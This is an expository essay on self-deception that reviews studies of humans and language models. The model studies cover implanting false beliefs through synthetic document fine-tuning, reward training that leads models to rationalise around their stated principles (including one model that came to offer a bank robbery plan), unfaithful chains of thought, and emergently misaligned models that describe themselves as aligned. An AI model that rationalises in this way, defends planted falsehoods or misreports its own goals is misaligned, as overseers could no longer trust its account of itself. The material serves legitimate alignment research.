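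These experiments are all about ability or somebody else's character. None tests whether hiding a selfish *motive* from oneself helps to hide it from others, which is the part of Trivers's theory that applies to Batson's participants. Researchers could test this by having people who ignored the coin explain their decision to the person who got the dull task, and seeing whether those who sincerely thought they had been fair were more believable.

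### Useful to whom?

Self-deception could help people persuade others without having evolved for that purpose. In *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?* (2011), Hugo Mercier attributes self-deception to other features of the mind: people like to think well of themselves, look for reasons to support what they already think, and have no access to their unconscious. He adds that biased beliefs can make people worse at getting their message across and turn a lie into something more damaging to a relationship.

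Schwardmann and van der Weele's results partly support both sides. In their first experiment, people who expected no meeting were 7.8 points too confident, and the prospect of persuading someone added only 4.2. Most of the overconfidence therefore had some other source, although that source could be a habit people form because they often need to impress others. Mercier still has to explain the extra 4.2 points. Perhaps contestants began thinking of arguments for their own ability as soon as they heard about the meetings, and convinced themselves.

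Other critics doubt that self-deception needs an audience. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, suggests that it may have evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, objects that Trivers's theory can explain only cases where there is someone else to deceive. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, think that von Hippel and Trivers overlook the moral discomfort of deceiving people. They explain some self-deceptive behaviour as self-signalling. On their view, a participant might flip the coin to give herself evidence that she is fair.

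Batson's coin experiment suggests that people want to look fair both to themselves and to others. Half of the participants flipped the coin when the other person would never learn how the tasks were divided. When the other person would be told, 80 per cent flipped it, and they took the good task just as often.

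## Language models taught false facts

In the experiments with cold water, answer keys and coins, people wanted to hold their false beliefs. Such beliefs might last because people want to keep them, or because people are bad at finding their own errors regardless of what they want. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a language model a false belief that it has no motive to keep, then asking it to check that belief.

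Teaching a language model a false fact is not self-deception, because other people install the belief and no desire sustains it. It more closely resembles the case of the woman whose bookkeeper gave her the wrong figures, except that the model has usually seen the correct fact too. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), although it had learned the usual temperature, 350°F, from its original training.

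### Forty thousand documents about cake

Researchers call the method synthetic document fine-tuning. It has five steps:

1. The researchers start from a description, often several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.
2. Another language model proposes kinds of document that people in this world would write, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then particular documents of each kind.
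3. It writes 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and revises them to make them clearer and more consistent.
4. The researchers put the same short marker at the top of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the model on the mixture. It learns to predict each next piece of text, as in its original training, except that the researchers leave the marker out of what it has to predict.

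(Developers can also write such documents about the model itself, which a later case takes up.)

The fourth step keeps the model from bringing up the claim constantly. Without it, a model that learned a false story about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, could mention the drug to someone asking about careers in health policy.

It made no difference whether the documents quoted well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. The variety of the documents mattered more. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions, but it used the claim much less in tasks that involved it indirectly.

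Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that take less computing. In prompting, they stated the claim in the instructions a model reads before a conversation, using the best of 20 versions that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. In direct editing, they changed some of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the model associated "the optimal temperature for cake baking" with 450°F instead of 350°F.

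### Three measures and four kinds of claim

Slocum and colleagues define *belief depth* as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in the ordinary way. They measured it in three ways.

To test *generality*, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved the claim without mentioning it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. To test *robustness*, they challenged the model or told it to examine its own beliefs. To test *internal representation*, they compared how the model internally processed the claim with how it processed things it already knew.

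They used 24 false claims in four classes. The first two classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training material ends.

| Class | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed in December 2024. |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022. |
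| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Blatant | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |

The cake claim counts as blatant, although it is much less absurd than some others in its class, such as the claim that the Berlin Wall was a hoax.

### What survived

Prompting and document training both passed the tests of generality for most claims. For example, the cake model factored the high temperature into the bakery's budget. Direct editing mostly failed, and often taught a model one consequence of a claim without the rest.

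The difference between prompting and document training appeared when the researchers challenged the models. In one test they told each model that it had just learned something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", then asked about the vote in Kansas, where voters had rejected the amendment. The prompted model gave the correct answer, but the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52 per cent to 48.

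Across the 24 claims, this warning only slightly lowered the document-trained models' belief. They also maintained the claims in a four-turn debate with another model, which pointed out contradictions in their story. The Kansas model responded to each objection with more details, such as an unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties.

A warning like this doesn't identify which belief is false. Like Raymond Wilder with his textbook, a model that has learned millions of facts could accept that it is wrong about something without much doubting the result in Kansas. But the warning came just before a question about Kansas, and a careful reasoner would have taken that as a hint that the false belief was about Kansas.

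The models were also poor at working out for themselves what they had been taught. When the documents carried the marker and were mixed with web pages, a model could hardly ever name the subject if the researchers asked what false information it had recently learned. It often revealed the claim when they asked instead whether it had any surprising beliefs, because the documents had repeatedly described their contents as surprising.

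Slocum and colleagues also put the warning in the training documents. At the top of every document, they wrote that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the document's false statements. These labels weakened the models' belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones.

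The models could understand the labels. When the researchers showed them the documents and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were not. Like the man who became a Zoroastrian, they had information that should have protected them but did not apply it. This may be because fine-tuning makes the text of a document more likely without any step at which the model has to decide whether to trust it. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models overlooked the labels during training or took them in and absorbed the claims anyway.

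The models' belief in the blatantly false claims was more fragile. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in solving physics problems and even in estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked the model what was false in a passage stating the law, it picked out the law. Models sometimes found such errors more easily when told that a different model had written the passage.

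### Thinking for longer

To test whether a model would find its mistake if it had more time to think, the researchers taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out a chain of thought before answering. They told it to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was, and varied how much it wrote. They asked for zero to 30 steps of reasoning, told it to think for five seconds or a whole working day, and in some runs forced it to use an exact number of tokens.

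None of this consistently reduced belief in the claims. In one run the model noted that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes, but after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning it decided on 450°F. Models changed position partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. When they did, they usually moved towards the truth on blatantly false claims and away from it on plausible ones. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because beyond that the model only repeated itself.

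How the question was asked therefore mattered more than how long the models reasoned. When asked to find the error in a passage, models identified blatantly false claims that they still accepted after long reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers have not trained models to question their firm beliefs. If so, models with that training might do better, though developers may not find the skill worth teaching. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones believed the false claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

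Outside evidence reduced belief in the false account much more than introspection did. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned the true account, belief in the false one fell substantially. But a model that had never had the special training often accepted the false account when the search returned that instead, so the drop does not show that the models were good at recognising the truth.

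These results help explain one part of the human cases. Ellen's wish to pass may be why she came to believe she was doing well, but we don't need it to explain why the belief would survive her checking it. A mind that checks a belief against its other beliefs, and has no record of where the belief came from, can accept a false one without any motive to do so.

### Looking for the truth inside

A model might say that cakes bake at 450°F while its internal computations still mark the statement as false. Gur and Sackeim tested for the same possibility in people by measuring how much they sweated. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to classify statements as true or false from these numbers.

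Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe classified all but the most blatantly false claims as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. But it gave the same result for models that had only read the claim in a prompt, and these models often dropped the claim when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

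In a harder test, they taught a smaller model 20 false claims and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 subjects they had taught it nothing about. They looked for a single pattern that separated truth from falsehood across all 60. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. It identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

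The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probe flagged. The probe relied partly on signs of falsehood, but also on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and whether it sounded normal or surprising. Since the synthetic documents used so many words for surprise, the probe may have been detecting their style.

### One model for any false statement

Each new claim requires another round of document training. This is inconvenient for researchers who want to see how a model would behave if it believed, for example, that nobody was testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a single model treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew.

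The researchers wrote documents about thousands of false facts and placed the relevant fact in the tag before each one. They trained the model to predict the document but not the tag, so it could learn a general rule that whatever is in the tag is true in the text that follows. Then they tested the model on facts it had never seen.

They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the fact and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. By this measure Qwen3-8B, the small model they mainly used, scored 0.09 on simple questions before this training, because it often followed the tagged fact but nearly always named its source. The rate was 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase.

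The same generator had written both the training and test facts, which probably helped. On false statements from two public collections, the rate was only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 facts.

Some of the trained models invented explanations to defend their false facts. One model's tag contained the statement that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976, the model blamed the confusion on a rebranding in 2006.

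But the belief was weaker than when a model is trained on documents about one fact at a time. Sutradhar and Roger questioned the model on 80 facts and contradicted it twice in each conversation. It still asserted the false fact afterwards in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from mentioning the tag, rewarding it for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The share that survived two contradictions rose to 55 per cent. They warn that this training makes their measure harder to trust. The reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so the model could have earned it by not mentioning the tag, while believing the fact no more than before.

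Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are a reason to take the warning seriously. After document training with thousands of facts, the model acted on about nine in ten of the test facts. But it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most a fifth of cases, so most of what looked like belief was the model following the tag.

They therefore wanted evidence that didn't depend on what the model wrote. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates the numbers in the middle of a model's processing into the words they point towards. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

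This count averaged 0.53 just after the original model had read a false fact in the tag, and 0.007 after a true one. In the model trained on tagged documents, the counts were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the difference had almost disappeared.

This is better evidence than the belief rate, because nobody had trained the model to lower the count. But part of the drop reflects a general change in how the models handle false statements in prompts. When Sutradhar and Roger put well-known falsehoods in the prompt without the tag, the count also fell, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Models should also be more likely to abandon facts with a higher count when challenged. The model with the extra reinforcement learning was, but in the model without it, the count did not predict which facts would be abandoned.

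Teaching a model a falsehood can also affect more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite", were real. The original model gave these things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average was 0.34 for models that had learned one false fact from documents and 0.12 for the tag model. All the models remained confident about things that do exist. This may resemble what happened to Nick, whose standards of evidence changed along with his belief about evolution.

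### Is it belief?

A sceptic could say that these models are only pretending to believe the false facts. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* makes this objection with an experiment. Its author told a model to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer every question accordingly. The model scored 100 per cent on four tests of belief that earlier researchers had used for document training. It did about as well when the author also warned it that it had just learned something false.

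The author considers the reply that this is like fooling a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample. The test may still work on unaltered samples. But researchers developing a way to implant beliefs need to know that they haven't accidentally taught the model to pretend, and they can't learn that from a test that a pretending model can pass.

Slocum and colleagues found more of a difference between models that were pretending and models trained on documents. The pretending models scored well on ordinary questions but much worse when the researchers told them to scrutinise their answers. In situations where a false answer would do real harm, they mostly abandoned the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff, while the models trained on documents were much more likely to keep them.

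Whether a model will do harm doesn't always distinguish the two, however. The LessWrong author tried to teach the model that bleach is a good sports drink, but no method got it to recommend drinking bleach, possibly because the documents had taught the claim badly. Another model, R1, complied with a harmful request in a scenario it described as fictional in its reasoning.

Slocum and colleagues found better evidence by changing the training. They trained models on conversations that asserted the false claims, with an instruction to pretend the claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the models no longer asserted the claims. Labels saying "this is false" had not kept models from adopting the plausible claims, but the instruction to pretend did. If document training had only taught models to play a part, it is hard to see why this instruction would have made such a difference.

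By Bennett's formula, which is based on how someone is disposed to act, the Kansas model comes close to believing the false result. The model gave it when asked, defended it in a debate and kept it after a warning. Calling this a belief requires no claim about whether the model has experiences. The gravity model is harder to classify, since it calculated with a law it would identify as false on another occasion. Schwitzgebel's "in-between believing" describes it better than a plain yes or no. The large model that kept citing its prompt is the weakest candidate for belief, because it behaved like someone who has agreed to take a statement for granted.

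## Language models that argue for what they were trained to do

Ellen wanted to pass biology, but the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F had nothing to gain from the higher temperature. Training can, however, give a language model something a little like a wish. If developers reward one kind of answer often enough, the model tends to give it, even before considering the particular question. Researchers can then give the model written principles that ask for the opposite, and check whether it follows them in its chain of thought or reasons its way around them.

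Finding a way around them would be motivated reasoning, which means steering toward a conclusion one already favours, for example by dwelling on the points that support it and playing down the others.

### A reward now or a larger one later

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on choices between an immediate reward and a larger one that comes later. A question of this kind might ask whether to take $500 today or $800 in a year. The training went like this:

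1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of more than 200 questions, reasoning before each answer.
2. An answer scored 1 if it recommended the immediate reward and 0 if it didn't.
3. The researchers took the best and the worst answer to each question and trained the model to write more like the best and less like the worst.
4. They repeated this for ten rounds.

The researchers then tested the model on about 60 new questions, adding to its instructions a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured long-term benefit. A model that followed these principles would recommend waiting. The model had not seen them during training, and nobody had rewarded it for finding reasons not to follow them.

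The researchers used four other settings. In one, they rewarded the model for waiting and then asked it to prefer immediate rewards. In two, they trained it toward safe or risky choices and then asked for the opposite. In the last, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests and then gave it principles about avoiding harm. The model refused to explain how to rob a bank before this training, but offered a plan after four rounds.

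In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less as training went on, and their justifications became more strained. One model was given principles about valuing long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate reward. It misread a principle about being helpful and dismissed the later reward, saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to social change.

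Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score how motivated the reasoning was, from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 answers from the eighth round of training toward immediate rewards. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case they were at opposite ends of the scale.

The two raters agreed well, but both knew what the constitution asked for. A rater who knows that the right answer is to wait may find any argument for taking the money now a bit forced. Reasoning rated fully genuine became rarer at about the same rate as obedience to the constitution, so the scores may partly reflect which option the model chose. A small model may also just reason badly.

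Comparing the safe and risky settings helps rule out bad reasoning as the whole explanation. The model trained toward safe choices found reasons for caution when its principles favored risk, and the model trained toward risk found reasons for risk when its principles favored caution. Ordinary mistakes would not line up with each model's training.

Howe and Carroll's instructions may also have encouraged motivated reasoning. In the four settings about rewards and risks, they asked the model which response it believed was correct before it worked through the principles, which invites it to defend an answer it has already given. When they dropped this step, the models obeyed more often on average. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, though less smoothly.

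The researchers ran each experiment once, on one small model. Every training example conflicted with the later principles, and the researchers doubt that a leading AI company would train a model on such one-sided material. The results show that rewards can skew a model's arguments even when nobody rewards the arguments themselves, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Before the reasoning begins

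If the model has settled on the immediate reward before it starts to reason, its argument about the principles doesn't affect its choice. We can't tell from its chain of thought whether this has happened, because the text might look the same either way. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, investigated this question by examining the internal activity of three small models. They used hints rather than new training to make the models lean toward an answer.

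Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints said that an expert favoured an option. Others presented the option as the model's own earlier answer and asked it to explain its reasoning, or put the option in a tag that marked it as correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin count it as motivated reasoning if a model answers C without a hint but A when the hint points to A. Their main tests used only cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint.

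They then trained probes, like those Slocum and colleagues used to look for belief, to recognise these cases from the numbers inside the model. Given one case in which the hint would change the answer and one in which it wouldn't, a probe applied before the model began reasoning correctly identified which was which 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

For the cases in which a model chose the hinted option, they also asked whether it would have chosen that option anyway. Here the early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for one of the three models.

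So the outcome is partly predictable before the reasoning begins. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to an answer early and then justify it, but their results don't establish this, because the probe may instead have detected that the model was unsure. If you know that a friend has never studied chemistry, you can predict that she will accept a hint about the boiling point of bromine, even though she hasn't made up her mind yet.

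Another of their results may not be evidence of commitment. At the start of one model's reasoning, a probe could identify the option named in the hint with 99 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. This could mean that the model returned to the hint when it was time to answer. But probes could also recover the hinted option at the end when the model had *not* followed the hint, so they may only show that the model still represented the hint.

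A better test would be to change the internal activity that the early probe detects and see whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin propose such interventions as a next step.

Following a hint also isn't always a fault. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a student who changes her answer after hearing it may be sensible. The fault in these cases is that the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Howe and Carroll treat this as a separate problem, which researchers call unfaithfulness. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so it could be faithful even if the reasoning was biased from the start. A model deceived by its own argument would produce a chain of thought like this.

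### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Hints changed answers most often when they presented an option as the model's own earlier answer. Psychologists have long studied whether people also adjust their views to fit what they have already said or done. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their thoughts and actions conflict, and that they may change an attitude to relieve it. Daryl Bem later argued that attitudes can change without discomfort, because people infer them from their own behaviour.

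In a standard experiment, students write an essay arguing for a view they reject, such as raising tuition fees, and then report their attitude toward it. Festinger's theory predicts that attitudes will change more in students who believe they chose to write the essay, because the others can tell themselves that they were following orders.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 900 conversations. In each, the model wrote an essay for or against the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, or one about a topic in statistics. In half the conversations, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but one kind of essay would be more useful to them. They then asked it to set the essay aside and rate Putin based on its broad knowledge of the world.

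The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, where 0 is the average of all the conversations.

| Essay | Told what to write | Given a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

After writing an essay, GPT-4o shifted its ratings toward the view it had argued for. Compared with its ratings after the statistics essay, the shifts were about a third larger when the model had a choice. Better essays don't seem to explain this, since the difference remained after Lehr and colleagues controlled for another model's ratings of the essays. They concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, but said their results don't show consciousness.

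Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that everything in a conversation affects what a language model writes next, whoever wrote it. They ran three new versions of an earlier, smaller experiment by Lehr's team, and in some conversations they supplied the essay themselves. GPT-4o's ratings still shifted, so the model can move toward a view without having argued for it.

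But that earlier experiment didn't compare choice with orders, so these repetitions don't explain why choice made the shift larger. Cummins and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording often affect language models in strange ways, and adding "you can choose freely" may be one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o *mimics* human dissonance, and that new data invalidated their critics' evidence.

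Another problem with the comparison with people is that they may not behave as the theory predicts. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Writing against their own view did change people's attitudes, but having a choice made no significant difference. The 1983 experiment they based theirs on had found a very large effect of choice, but with only ten people in each group.

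Defenders of the theory replied that participants who were given no choice still felt moderately free. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept in *When Replication Fails* that this is a reason for caution, but they found nine earlier studies in which such participants felt even freer and researchers still reported support for the theory.

The effect of choice on GPT-4o was closer to what psychology textbooks describe than to what the largest experiment found. The model may have learned the pattern from the many descriptions of dissonance in its training material. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, had the language model Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments, but it showed no change of attitude until they gave it a series of reasoning steps based on Festinger's, Bem's or a related theory. Even then, they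 had to adjust the simulations by hand.

A model's opinion of a politician may also be unusually easy to change. By contrast, when Lerman (2026) gave four models evidence against their answers about health in *Confident but Conflicted*, clearly false claims persuaded almost none of them.

### Has the model convinced itself?

A person who is fooled by her own argument goes on to rely on its conclusion. The women in Kunda's experiment who drank a lot of coffee presumably kept drinking it. If the model trained toward immediate rewards really believed that its principles favoured $500 today, that belief should affect more than its recommendation. If it doesn't, the simpler explanation is that training fixed the recommendation and the model wrote the kind of text that usually precedes one.

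Researchers could test whether the model's argument persuaded it by making the model answer immediately, or by replacing its reasoning with a sound argument for waiting. If it still recommends the $500 just as often, its own argument did not persuade it. Howe and Carroll think that their questions can be answered without a chain of thought, which makes this result likely. But the arguments did sometimes mislead smaller or similar models that were checking the answers.

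A more direct test would have the model grade someone else's advice. Suppose another assistant, working under the same principles, tells the user to wait for the $800. The trained model would grade this advice before writing its own argument in one conversation, and after writing it in another. If it approves the advice before but rejects it after, writing the argument has changed how it reads the principles. If it rejects the advice both times, its training is enough to explain the grade. If it approves both times, it can read the principles correctly and misreads them only when making its own recommendation.

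Cummins and colleagues' experiment suggests also showing the model the same argument under someone else's name. If its grades change just as much, the model is open to persuasion in general and not more easily persuaded by its own arguments. Being more easily persuaded by its own arguments would be closer to what Festinger and Bem had in mind.

Lehr and colleagues asked for the ratings while the essay was still in the conversation, so they did not test whether the change would last without it. They had also switched off ChatGPT's memory, so each new conversation started without the essay. A student who has talked herself into supporting higher fees can still favour them after losing her essay. Researchers could look for something similar in GPT-4o by deleting the essay and leaving only a record that the model had chosen to write it. If the ratings still shifted, the text of the essay could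 not be the cause, and the model might be inferring its attitude from its behaviour, as Bem thought people do.

Howe and Carroll's models already have some of what self-deception requires. Their choices steer toward an immediate reward, which is therefore their goal in the sense used here, and this goal biases how they treat principles that are in plain view. There is no good evidence yet that they also have the false belief. If they do, the belief is probably as much about themselves as about the principles, because a model that sincerely thought it was following its constitution would be wrong about its own goal.

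## Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Other researchers have asked models they knew to be harmful what kind of system they were, a question Howe and Carroll did not ask their models. An AI system is *aligned* if its goals and conduct are ones its developers and users could rightly want. A harmful model that sincerely called itself aligned would be wrong about its own goals, as Rebecca was about her move to California, and its developers might rely on that description.

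### How bad training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models, asking each of them eight open-ended questions 30 times. Another model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 averaged 93 before the fine-tuning and 42 after, while a copy trained on secure code averaged 94.

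An answer counts as emergent misalignment only if it is coherent and lies outside the subject of the training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model trained on risky financial advice will probably give bad answers about making money quickly, which is unsurprising. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that bad training consistently caused emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and that stopping the training earlier usually prevented it.

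One explanation is that a malicious character would write insecure code, so training a model on such code strengthens that character in the model. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect a model that acts maliciously to describe itself as malicious.

### Six versions of one model

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this on six copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, training one on insecure code and the others on harmful material about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security.

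The test of conduct had 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous activities. Each copy answered every question ten times, and another model scored how harmful the answers were. The result was the share of questions for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful. This indicates how badly a model can behave, not how it usually behaves, and the shares were lower when each question was asked only once.

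To measure how each copy described itself, the researchers showed it 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and asked which system in each pair it resembled more. A pair might contrast a cautious system that challenges stereotypes with one that considers gender equality unnecessary.

| Training material | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
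| Finance, sports, medicine | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security | 0% | 97% |
| Law | 0% | 92% |

The security and law models were about as harmful as the three that described themselves correctly, so a difference in severity can't explain the result. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar split when they trained copies of another model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the same six subjects.

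However, asking a model to choose between two descriptions can miss a smaller change. When the models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the code, security and law models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Training had shifted their self-descriptions, but they still rated themselves closer to aligned than to misaligned.

The models may also have rejected some descriptions because the details were wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

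### Recognising their own answers

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented one and asked which it would be more likely to give. The code model picked its own answer 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was harmful. The finance model picked its own answer 99 per cent of the time when that answer was harmful, but often picked the invented one when its own was harmless.

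The test gives little evidence about whether the code model recognised its own answers, even though the model seems to be disowning what it has done. Each real answer was paired with an invented one of the opposite kind. A model that always picked the harmless answer would score 100 per cent when the real answer was harmless and 0 per cent when it was harmful, which is close to how the code model scored.

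Two models without harmful training did something similar in a comparable test in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026). They mostly disowned their own responses that a monitor had flagged as deceptive. The code, security and law models may simply have kept most of the self-description they had before the harmful training.

All six models rated their own harmful answers as less harmful than they were, and their harmless ones as more harmful. They rated other models' answers in much the same way. If the code model had been protecting a good opinion of itself, we would expect it to rate its own answers more leniently than those of other models.

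Weckauff and colleagues also looked for two patterns in the models' internal activity. One separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the other separated answers in which a model rated itself misaligned from those in which it rated itself aligned. In this preliminary analysis the two patterns were nearly unrelated, so a model's conduct could change without its self-description changing. But the patterns were just as unrelated in the finance model, which described itself correctly, so this doesn't explain why only three of the models described themselves incorrectly.

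Self-descriptions can also change when behavior doesn't. In a further experiment, copies that had learned to claim consciousness before the harmful training rated themselves as more misaligned than copies that hadn't, but they behaved no worse.

### When self-descriptions follow conduct

Betley and colleagues had earlier found models that described themselves accurately without having been trained to do so. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to make risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained on insecure code that can state, "The code I write is insecure".

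In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained copies of three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the more harmful models generally rated themselves as more harmful. The rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that harmfulness and self-ratings put the models in the same order.

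This result is compatible with the Qwen results, although the two seem to conflict. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated themselves 0.36 on average, which is within the range of the Qwen models that always chose the aligned description. Vaugrante and colleagues counted the rise from nearly zero as self-awareness, but a model's rating can rise that much and still be below the middle of the scale, where the model will call itself aligned if it has to choose.

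The correlation also depends heavily on comparing models before and after drastic training. Retraining lowered the trivia models' average self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but lowered their harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. Their self-descriptions improved more than their behavior did, especially in the two smaller sizes.

Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to call itself misaligned as just another behaviour, without examining itself. Similarly, an actor playing a villain can answer "Are you evil?" in character.

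What a model says about itself can also differ from what it does when its behavior is harmless, because it can learn to act on a preference well before it can describe it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose on behalf of fictional characters, for example to pick washing machines as Gregor Samsa would. Each character gave a hidden weight to features such as noise and price. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it gave when asked had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, this second correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

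### What ordinary models know about themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models that had received no harmful training. They ran three of them both with and without extra reasoning, for twelve entries in total. They used nine evaluations to measure behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations, such as across academic subjects.

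The table shows how well various predictions matched a model's measured behavior. A correlation of 0 means the predictions did not help identify where the model would behave worse.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with conduct |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
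| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Even when models had seen the exact questions, their self-predictions fitted other models' behavior (0.25) nearly as well as their own (0.27). On some tests, most of the variation in behavior was specific to individual models, so the result can't be explained by all the models behaving alike. The larger models did not predict themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

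Models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. Their predicted rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and their predicted accuracy on knowledge questions was higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparisons.

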